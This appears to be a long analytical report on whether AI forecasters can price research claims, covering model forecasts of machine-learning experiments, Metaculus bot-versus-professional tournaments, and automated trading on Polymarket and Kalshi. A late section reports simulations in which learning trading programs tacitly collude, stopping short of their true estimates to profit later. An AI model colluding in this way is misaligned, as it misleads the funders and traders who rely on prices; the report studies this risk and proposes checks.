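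Each task started with a mediocre program, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 (an open-weight model from China) proposed changes to it. Half the prompts asked for changes that would improve the score, and half for plausible changes that would make it worse. Each model then implemented its own ideas, which produced 288 experiments, 269 of them with usable results. Five models predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the new code.

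Because the tasks use different scoring scales, Bansal and colleagues divided every change by the standard deviation of the changes on that task (σ). They measured how well the predictions tracked the results with R², where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table, explained below, was calculated for this report from the other figures.

| Model | R² | Right about direction | Slope of predicted on actual change | Actual change per 1σ predicted |
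|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62σ |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would have been right roughly 57% of the time. All five models did better. The study did not compare them with human engineers. Each experiment ran only once, so chance variation in training may explain some of the errors, and nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

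Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. For the three strongest models, more reasoning and access to the new code both seemed to help, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

The experiments were new, but they used old competitions with published solutions. In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, Fable proposed recording whether the giver's username was known, a strong hint that someone sent a pizza. This improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and Kimi a drop of 0.54σ. Opus may have reasoned this out or learned it from old discussions of the competition. Either is fair when forecasting a new experiment on an old task, but predictions may be worse on tasks that nobody has written about.

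Bansal and colleagues also tested whether models favor their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, models' forecasts for their own ideas were on average only 0.01σ more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ). That is reassuring for short proposals with code attached, but in a finished paper a model's own style of argument has more room to sway its forecast.

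### Do models overstate effects or understate them?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because the slopes are below 1. For ideas that improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 forecast an average improvement of only about 1.2σ. This seems to contradict the economics study, where the forecasts were too large.

The two studies appear to fit their lines in opposite directions. Bansal and colleagues estimate the model's prediction from the actual change, whereas a trader needs to estimate the actual change from the prediction. The slope for the trader's estimate is R² divided by the reported slope, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. When Opus predicts an improvement of 2σ, the trader should therefore expect about 1.6σ. Predictions based on incomplete information will always fall short of the most extreme results, but that doesn't make them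 too small to trade on. When actual changes are estimated from predictions, the models overstated effects in both studies.

Hullman and colleagues describe two other large comparisons, in which simulated participants also overstated effects. A trader could correct for this by multiplying each forecast by a constant estimated from past results, such as 0.8.

Probabilities can have the opposite bias. Bansal and colleagues cite work by Alur and colleagues in which language models hedged towards 50% on yes-or-no questions. But the forecasts in the Center for Open Science contest were too extreme, so hedging has to be measured for each system.

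A trader gives up less profit by hedging than by being overconfident by the same amount. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.80 and a market with b = 100 opens at 0.50. Moving the price to 0.80 gains the trader about 19 on average. Stopping at 0.65 gains 14, while going to 0.95 gains only 5. Beyond about 0.96, the trader loses money on average.

### Which claims an AI trader could price well

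A forecast of an effect's size becomes a price when the trader works out how likely the study is to find a significant result. Suppose a new trial will have 1,600 participants in two equal groups. It can measure an effect with a standard error of about 0.05 SD, so the result will be significant if the estimate is above about 0.10 SD. Astra's typical error, once the noise in the studies is removed, was about 0.12 SD. If its errors follow a normal curve, the prices come out like this:

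| Forecast effect | Price of "will find a significant effect" |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 0.78 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.51 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.36 |

So the AI trader would have a useful opinion on trials with large expected effects and almost none on trials near the threshold. Many research claims concern small effects. The median effect in the SCORE replications was a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to about 0.20 SD in a comparison of two equal groups. Forecasting a replication also differs from forecasting a new trial, because the trader can see the original estimate but must adjust for published estimates tending to be too high. Vivalt's results provide little evidence about how well an AI would do this.

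Vivalt found that models tended to forecast trials with longer registrations more accurately, although this may be because better-planned trials are easier to predict. A market operator could ask for a detailed plan before listing a claim.

Claims about machine-learning experiments look easier to price. If Opus 5.5 had given a probability of 0.82 to whichever direction it predicted, its Brier score would have been about 0.15, better than the 0.20 that the Center for Open Science wants from replication forecasts. The test used small, familiar tasks, and half of the ideas were deliberately bad, so results of ordinary research proposals would probably be harder to forecast. Still, contracts on these experiments could settle quickly, because each experiment had a 15-minute time limit.

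### Vetting traders before admitting them

An operator should begin with questions that have no public answer, because a backtest on famous replications would favour the model with the best memory, which is no help on new claims. The operator could collect each applicant's forecasts for replications under way, store them with a date, and score them when the results arrive. Applicants could use web search without restriction, since the answers do not yet exist. If the operator has to use finished studies, Paleka and colleagues' gap of a few months after the training cutoff is the minimum, and the operator should also use recall probes to remove claims that a model recognises.

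The applicant should also have to beat a simple forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the commercial prediction market Polymarket. On questions that settled from mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.25 baseline. But only a minority of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave every question the overall rate would have scored 0.216. Most of the models' apparent advantage therefore came from knowing that the things people bet on usually don't happen. For replications, the operator could require applicants to beat both the overall replication rate and the forecast from the original p-value.

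Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference. An operator who has approved one version of a trader therefore needs to test the next one. The operator should also test each field separately, because every model's accuracy varied more between fields than the Claude versions differed from each other.

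The main obstacle is that the test needs many settled claims. If an applicant's true Brier score is 0.23 and the simple forecast scores 0.25, an operator would need about 360 settled claims to detect the difference reliably, more than SCORE replicated in its entire programme. Forecasts of effect sizes give more information per study than yes-or-no forecasts, so asking for both would help. In machine learning, an operator could run 300 new experiments in about three days on one computer, but passing that test would not qualify a trader for psychology.

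In most fields, then, an operator can't be confident about a trader before letting it in. It would be safer to start new traders with little cash and let their budgets grow with their profits. But a trader can also profit from seeing results early. Vivalt's searches found results in slides and seminar abstracts before the papers came out, and an AI trader that monitors such sources could buy the winning contracts without forecasting anything. The operator should therefore close each market before the replication team starts to share its findings.

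## Human professionals and AI bots in the Metaculus forecasting tournaments

Replications finish too slowly to show how fast AI forecasters are catching up with people. The longest record of bots and people answering the same questions comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that has run tournaments for bots since 2024. The questions cover elections, prices, company news and other public events, and they settle within months. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so leakage is not a concern.

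### How the tournaments work

According to Metaculus's report on its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions between January and mid-April. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. The bots submitted forecasts through a software interface. Developers could improve their bots during the season, but the schedule left them little chance to help with individual questions.

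Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered a random sample of 99 of the same questions. Metaculus selects Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

The main comparison is between two teams. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through a lucky run on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is

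100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots give an event a probability of 0.66 and the Pros give it 0.60. The bots score 9.5 if it happens and −16.3 if it doesn't.

The head-to-head score has the same formula as a trader's profit under the LMSR. With b = 100, it equals what the bots would earn by moving the price from the Pros' forecast to their own.

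### From a clear human lead to a near tie

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season with a Pro team. The last column converts the score into a ratio. For example, 84% means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 84% of the probability the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
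| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | almost 100% |

The Pros clearly beat the bots in the first quarter of 2025. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the results for Metaculus, found a p-value of 0.0014 with a two-sided t-test on 96 shared questions. All ten Pros also ranked above every individual bot.

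By spring 2026 the Pros' lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. A one-sided t-test gave a p-value of 0.247, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a Pro lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove a tie, because the tournament was too small to detect such a small lead reliably. The confidence interval implies that scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, so reliably detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 shared questions, or 17 tournaments of this size.

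The bots did improve, since the spring 2026 interval does not overlap with either interval from 2025. But some of the change from the first quarter of 2025 came from a different mix of questions. One in four of the shared questions was multiple-choice then, and the bots averaged −37.5 on those. In spring 2026, only 9 of the 99 were multiple-choice. With the spring mix, the first-quarter gap would have been about 12 points instead of 17.7, but the second-quarter gap would still have been about 19.

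In spring 2026, the Pros led the bots by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the type that a research-claim market uses. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numeric answers. These samples are small.

The Pros also came closer than the bots on 64% of all the shared questions, which would be very unlikely if each question were a coin toss. But a forecaster who is slightly too bold often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. A trader's profit depends on the average, where the two teams were almost level.

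The summer tournament was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Four Pros outscored every bot, compared with nine in spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them, so the Metaculus comparison is better evidence.

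### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with anyone on the website but cannot win prizes. Participants can update their forecasts while a question is open, and those whose forecasts are most accurate for the longest time score the most points. This scoring suits bots that can check the news all day.

In early 2025, a Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o1 model came 25th of 617 in the Cup. One of the 42 questions asked how high the better of two Metaculus bots would finish. According to Wilson and Bash, the o1 bot predicted its own rank much better than the human crowd did, and that one question lifted it from 34th place to 25th.

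In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay written during the summer Cup, reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it. On 5 September a bot won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat entries from four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

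The Cup result is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. With hundreds of entrants and about 50 questions, luck strongly affects who comes first. As Hindustan Times notes, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the Cup covers only about four months. Metaculus also reveals the crowd's forecast partway through a question, so a Cup bot can learn from human forecasters.

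### What separated good bots from weak ones

At first, the choice of language model mattered most. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers into one forecast. In early 2025 the one running o1 won the bot tournament. The one running GPT-4o fell from 4th in the third quarter of 2024 to 17th and then to 44th of 45, as stronger bots passed it and its background knowledge got older.

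In spring 2026, Metaculus ran standard and higher-reasoning versions of eight models, and the higher-reasoning version scored better for all eight. The higher-reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points, and the standard version scored 4.6.

Scaffolding, the code that directs a model's research and combines its answers, later became more important. An early sign came in 2025, when a bot that used GPT-4o to call tools step by step beat the simple GPT-4o bot by 11 points. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. By spring 2026 the best simple bot had dropped to 18th of 173.

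The choice of search tool made little difference in spring 2026, when eleven bots ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The bots with the two best-scoring tools averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, but their margins of error overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. Many developers still believe that the quality of research limits their bots' performance.

Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares survey answers from the makers of 48 spring bots with the bots' scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was the best predictor of a high score, with a correlation of 0.42, but no result remained significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features.

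Averaging the bots' forecasts helped up to a point. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In summer, according to Wilson, the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the bots had been in 2024. A bot-only market that gave every applicant the same cash could have the same problem, at least until the weaker bots lost their money.

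### Averaging the Pros and the bots

Metaculus reports the two teams' scores separately, but the scores allow a rough estimate of how a combined forecast would have done. The logarithmic score of the average of two probabilities is at least the average of their individual scores. The excess is roughly d²/800, where d is the head-to-head score on that question, so it grows as the forecasts move apart.

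In spring 2026, halfway was about 0.6 points below the Pros, and the typical disagreement adds a bonus of about 0.4. The combined forecast would have scored about 0.2 points below the Pros alone and one point above the bots alone. In the first quarter of 2025 the teams disagreed much more, which makes the bonus almost 4 points, but the bots were so far behind that the average would still have scored about 5 points below the Pros. (These estimates treat every question as yes-or-no.)

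Combining the bots' forecasts with the Pros' would have added almost nothing to the Pros' accuracy in either season, because the bots were too weak in 2025 and the two teams were making nearly the same forecasts by 2026.

The Pros' forecasts may already combine human and AI work. Wilson and Bash suggest that better AI research tools may have helped the Pros in early 2025. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster. If the Pros use AI heavily, their lead over the bots measures how much people add to AI, which was very little in 2026.

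### The case for dropping human traders

In a market with b = 100 dollars that opened at the bots' forecast, the ten Pros together would have earned an average of 1.25 dollars per question in spring 2026, for up to three days' work on each question. A year earlier they would have earned about 20 dollars per question. Even 4.87 dollars, the upper end of the spring 2026 interval, would not attract professionals.

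Bots are also far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a question similar to those research funders face, on whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% after five minutes, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right, but a funder would have made the same decision with the human forecast as with either bot's.

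*Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, and that AI systems can do this analysis. The forecaster used to give more weight to the feel for events that people acquire by living. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results published as documents in Amharic. For a research claim, a similar system could check every statistic in the paper and read all the earlier studies on the effect, which few human traders would do for a small profit.

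Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance puts on accuracy. If they are right, people and bots will stay roughly level, which would still favour the cheaper forecaster.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The Metaculus tournaments leave out the specialists most worth keeping in a market on research claims. Pros are good general forecasters, and on questions about car deliveries or elections they mostly read the same public sources as the bots. A tie between pros and bots is weak evidence about how bots would compare with a specialist who has worked in the laboratory that ran the study.

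Such a specialist may know, for example, that three groups tried to repeat the finding, failed and never published. That knowledge differs from the general judgement discussed in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, which is a feel for how events tend to go. More analysis can replace that feel, but it can't reveal a failed experiment that left no public trace.

A fact like that can be worth much more than the Pros' lead. Suppose bots price a claim at 0.70, and a researcher who knows of the three failed attempts correctly puts the probability at 0.30. In a market with b = 100, she can expect to gain about 34 by moving the price to 0.30. If one claim in ten had such a trader, the average gain across all claims would be 3.4, nearly three times the Pros' spring lead.

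How often traders know such things is uncertain, and the evidence from research-claim markets is discouraging. The people interviewed about the Penn State hybrid markets had relied largely on information that a language model can also read. But traders in those markets were recruited by broad field, and a trader from the right discipline may still know nothing about the study in question.

Research claims also differ from Metaculus questions in ways that may hurt the bots. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "no", and the prompt for Metaculus' own bots told them to give extra weight to the status quo. Replications succeed about half the time, so favoring the status quo doesn't help with them. In the January 2026 round of the Center for Open Science contest, which overlapped with the spring tournament, the median automated entry ranked claims less accurately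 than people had in SCORE, though the people had forecast a different and much smaller set.

Most research claims will never be replicated, so forecasters have to predict whether a claim would hold up if somebody repeated the study. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions like this than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they expected gradual improvement.

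### Observations that would decide the argument

The most direct test of whether specialists' unwritten knowledge improves forecasts would apply the Metaculus design to research claims. Bots, general forecasters and specialists would forecast the same replications before the results came in, without seeing the other groups' forecasts. If specialists did no better against the bots than general forecasters did, that knowledge would add little. Reliably detecting a 5-point lead would take about 100 claims if forecasts differed as little as they did in spring 2026, and nearly 900 if they differed as much as they did in early 2025.

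If the specialists' advantage comes from unpublished knowledge, their lead should also be largest for new methods and small fields, where few follow-up studies exist, and smaller for effects that dozens of groups have tested in print. A lead that was the same everywhere would suggest instead that specialists read papers better, which bots may learn to do.

Researchers could also ask specialists to write down what they know about each claim and give the notes to the bots. If the bots matched the specialists, a market would need people to supply information but could leave the trading to programs. If specialists still did better, they would have been unable to put some of their judgement into words. The notes would have to come from people with no money on the claim, because a trader would have reason to withhold useful information or mislead the bots.

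The operator of a hybrid market could look for the same evidence in its trading records. Before trading, each person would state whether they had direct experience of the laboratory, the method or an unpublished attempt. After settlement, the operator would check whether those with experience made money when they traded against the bots' price. If they lost money over several hundred claims, the case for keeping them would be weak. If they made money, that would support keeping them, provided the profits came from claims where the published evidence pointed the other way and not from early news of the replication.

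## Automated traders and market makers on Polymarket and Kalshi

Programs already trade against people for real money on commercial exchanges, and we can see from their record how automated traders affect a market. The two largest exchanges are Polymarket, which records its trades on a blockchain, and Kalshi, its main US rival. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in trading during a single week in September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi.

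Both exchanges use an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Polymarket began with an automated market maker, which sets prices by formula, and later switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a reason: an automated market maker is worth its subsidy while traders are scarce, but once there are enough traders, they can quote prices to one another.

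Programs on these exchanges exploit price gaps, keep quotes open for other traders, or forecast events and bet on the forecasts. Only forecasting requires an opinion about the event, so a count of bots doesn't show how many are AI forecasters. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist, repeats reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots and that AI agents run more than 30% of its wallets. It gives no method for either count. The term "AI agent" can also cover products in which AI doesn't do the trading. In the investing app Public, AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, the customer approves them, and ordinary code makes the trades (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

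### Exploiting price gaps

Suppose three candidates are running for one office, and contracts on their winning cost 0.40, 0.35 and 0.19. One of the contracts must pay 1, so a trader who buys all three for 0.94 gains 0.06 whoever wins. This is arbitrage, and a program can search thousands of markets for it without any information about the candidates.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders took $39.6 million out of Polymarket in this way in the year to April 2025. About $29 million came from markets with several outcomes, like the election above, and $10.6 million from buying or selling both sides of a single yes-or-no question. Price gaps between separate markets yielded less than $0.1 million. The ten most profitable accounts together made $8.2 million, and the top account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions, about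 11 a day. The researchers call such activity "bot-like", though they did not identify any of the programs.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) uses a stricter definition and finds only 291,424 dollars for the same year. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped trades that one account made within about an hour, and had estimated the cost of unlikely outcomes that the account never bought. Gebele and colleagues counted only complete sets bought within ten minutes, or contracts that a trader converted into cash and other contracts within seconds of buying them. They also left out the 10.6 million, because Polymarket's "yes" and "no" offers are two views of one order book. The 40 million is an estimate of profits from trades that looked like arbitrage, but some of those trades carried risk because prices can move a lot in an hour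 and unlikely outcomes sometimes happen.

Profits have shrunk as more traders have joined. The median gain on a conversion was about 1 dollar until July 2024, about 20 cents through 2025 and about 8 cents by early 2026. Gaps persist mainly where a trader has to wait for settlement to collect the profit. Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 such gaps in their order-book sample, and 36 that a trader could close immediately by converting contracts.

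Arbitrage makes prices consistent but adds no information about the event. Under the LMSR, the two prices for a research claim always add up to 1, so arbitrage programs would have no opportunities within a single market. They could still keep the prices of linked claims consistent. If one contract pays when a replication reaches p < 0.05 and another pays when the same replication reaches p < 0.01, the second should never cost more than the first. An operator with thousands of claims could run such checks with a simple program.

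### Keeping quotes open, and losing to people who know more

Suppose a market maker thinks a claim is 50% likely to replicate, and offers to buy "will replicate" contracts at 48 cents and sell them at 52. If one trader buys a contract and another sells one, the maker keeps 4 cents whatever the result, or 2 cents a trade. But if a member of the replication team knows the replication has failed and sells the maker a contract, the maker loses 48 cents and needs 24 ordinary trades to recover it.

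Market makers protect themselves against better-informed traders by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. In the standard model, by Glosten and Milgrom (1985), the spread widens until the maker's gains from ordinary traders cover its losses to informed ones. If a share m of trades comes from people who know the result, and everyone else buys and sells equally often, a maker who starts at 0.50 breaks even by buying at (1 − m)/2 and selling at (1 + m)/2, so the spread equals m. With one informed trade in ten, the maker quotes 0.45 and 0.55. With one in three, the quotes are 0.33 and 0.67, too far apart to give much of a forecast.

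Commercial makers earn their money differently from the maker in the 4-cent example. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Regular makers earned 91.4% of their profit at settlement, by holding the side that other traders had underpriced, and the rest from buying and selling beforehand. Over about a day, the makers gained $45,300 and the ordinary traders lost $66,700. The paper also cites work by Dai and colleagues, which found that makers offered smaller amounts when a market neared its close with the result still in doubt.

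A small group supplies most of these quotes. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of maker addresses account for 84.1% of the volume that makers traded. Kalshi has its own trading arm and recruits hedge funds and trading firms as makers (Davis-Diver, 2026, *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*). Two large firms, Jump Trading and Susquehanna, make markets, but most others are holding back, partly because liquidity is patchy (Baird-Remba, 2026, *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*). If exchanges with billions of dollars in weekly volume have to recruit makers, a market on a memory experiment will not attract makers who trade for profit.

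Insiders are a threat even on large markets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six new accounts that made about 1.2 million dollars by buying shortly before a military strike in October 2024. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to make 409,881 dollars on Polymarket. According to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026), Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades in 2026 by mid-May, over twice as many as it investigated in all of 2025.

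Market makers are especially exposed to informed traders on research claims, because few people trade and some of them may have seen the data. In the large human replication markets, a claim drew fewer than six trades. If two of six trades came from someone who had heard the result, a maker would need to buy at 0.33 and sell at 0.67. An operator can exclude most people who know the result by barring the replication team and closing the market before data collection starts. A specialist who knows of three failed attempts could still trade, and should be able to, because the market is meant to gather that kind of knowledge.

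An order-book maker tries to avoid losing money to that specialist, while an LMSR operator pays her for her information. In a theoretical model with both systems, Zang and colleagues find that order-book makers set their quotes wide enough to keep informed traders away, and those traders go to the LMSR. They had no data from a market that offered both.

An AI market maker could still improve on the plain LMSR formula. Order-book makers can revise their quotes when news arrives, even if nobody trades (*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, 2026), but an LMSR price changes only when somebody trades. If a claim stands at 0.70 and a preprint reports a failed replication, the first trader to read it can push the price down to 0.10 and, with b = 100, gain 110 if the claim fails. A program that monitors new papers and lowers the price first would save the operator most of that money. But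 each reset is a bet by the operator, and a mistaken one can raise the maximum loss.

### Forecasting and betting on the forecast

AI forecasters have done worse at trading than their forecasts would suggest. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for the last month of that period and chose their own markets. Models that did more web research did no better. Six accounts over 57 days are a small sample, and developers have released several generations of models since.

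*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports the same pattern on another benchmark, where leading models matched the accuracy of market prices but did not break even. This is because forecasts that are only as accurate as the price earn nothing on average under the LMSR, and fees and the spread on a commercial exchange turn that into a loss. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four models "predict alike and cannot beat the market" on the tournament's matches.

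Few human traders beat the market either. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites a finding by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that a few percent of Polymarket accounts cause most of the price movement towards the correct outcome. Models have a better chance where that small group is absent. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), FiveThirtyEight's election model scored 0.233 on who would control the US House, compared with 0.261 for Polymarket and 0.264 for Kalshi (lower is better). This is one contract that traded on only 21 days, but a thinly traded contract is the closest commercial equivalent to a research claim.

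### What an AI-set opening price saves

An AI forecaster doesn't need to beat a busy market to be useful, because it can set the price before anyone trades. Under the LMSR, the operator loses b·ln(final price/opening price) on the winning contract. If the final price p is calibrated, the claim replicates with probability p, and the expected loss from an opening price of p0 is

b·[p·ln(p/p0) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))].

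The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when the opening price is right and grows quickly as the opening price gets worse. These are the costs with b = 100 dollars:

| Opening price | Final price | Expected cost per claim | Cost for 10,000 such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | $19.3 | $193,000 |
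| 0.70 | 0.80 | $2.6 | $26,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | $8.2 | $82,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | $58.3 | $583,000 |

For claims that end at 0.80, opening at 0.70 instead of 0.50 saves about $167,000 over 10,000 claims. For claims that end at 0.30, opening at 0.80 instead of 0.50 costs an extra $500,000 over the same number of claims. If a quarter of the claims were of the second kind, the losses would cancel the savings.

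The 167,000 figure also overstates the AI's saving, because it assumes that every claim priced at 0.70 deserved a higher price. A calibrated forecaster who says 0.70 also opens some markets that end at 0.60, and opening those at 0.50 would have been slightly cheaper. For a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are not extreme, the average saving over an opening at 0.50 is roughly 2b(0.25 − Brier score). A rough estimate for round 2 of the Center for Open Science contest suggests that a calibrated version of the best-known kind of system would score about 0.23, which saves 4 dollars a claim, or 40,000 over 10,000 claims. At the center's target of 0.20, the saving would be about 100,000. The free forecast from the p-value, which scored 0.216 on 70 studies, would save about 7 dollars a claim if it did as well elsewhere. An AI forecast that costs a few dollars would have to save enough beyond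 that to cover its cost.

The saving also reduces what traders earn. A specialist who moves a price from 0.50 to 0.80 expects to earn 19.3 dollars, but only 2.6 dollars if an AI opened the market at 0.70. Neither sum would pay for an afternoon's reading, but the smaller one makes her even less likely to look at the claim.

When nobody trades, the operator loses nothing, however wrong the opening price is. Suppose an AI sets an opening price of 0.80 on a claim that has a 0.30 chance of being true, and nobody trades. The expected Brier score is 0.46, worse than the 0.25 from an opening price of 0.50, but an operator who judged the system by its subsidy bill would count this as a success. Publishing the number of trades and the opening price beside each current price would let readers see which prices nobody has tested.

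### Programs that learn to collude

The discussion so far assumes that better-informed traders will push the price all the way to their own estimate. Programs that learn by trial and error may learn to stop before it gets there. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers ended up with wider spreads than competition should allow, though nobody had told them to cooperate. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites later simulations in which traders also learned to sustain collusive profits.

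*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* covers simulations in which Dou and colleagues (2025) found two ways this can happen. In the first, each program learns to trade cautiously on its information and to trade aggressively when the price suggests that a rival has stopped being cautious, so the threat of retaliation keeps them all cautious. In the second, a program tries an aggressive trade, loses by bad luck and never tries it again. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, even without a threat.

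In either case the price doesn't fully reflect what the traders know. If several AI traders believe a claim is 90% likely to replicate but stop buying at 0.75, they can buy again whenever less informed traders push the price down. A funder who relies on the 0.75 price is then misled.

It is uncertain how readily this happens outside simulations. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), two simulated sellers learned to set prices for their products. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of the simulations they had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. A research-claim market runs for a couple of weeks and settles once, so its traders would never get 50,000 rounds of practice there. But *Beyond Forecasting* notes that every experiment on a live market costs real money, so developers are likely to train trading programs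 in simulated markets, where they can run many rounds at little cost. A habit learned there could carry over to live markets.

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a formula sets the prices, so market makers can't collude on the spread. To catch traders who hold back, the operator could collect each AI trader's probability privately before the market opens. If those probabilities average 0.90 and the price stays near 0.75, someone should look at the trades.

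### Official warnings about shared models

Programs can also trade in the same direction simply because they run on the same model. According to CNA, the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators across countries), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England have all warned that wide use of common AI models could make markets more correlated and amplify stress. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, fears a "monoculture" in which firms lose any financial incentive to use a different model. In April, the committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In the commentary, the hydrologist objects that regulators are watching banks while thousands of individuals build trading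 agents on the same few models.

Regulators mainly fear that many firms will sell at once. That danger is small in a research-claim market, because the LMSR always buys and the operator's loss is limited. The danger there is false agreement, when traders running on the same model all buy the same weak claim. How often this would happen depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate, and the commercial exchanges provide little evidence on that.

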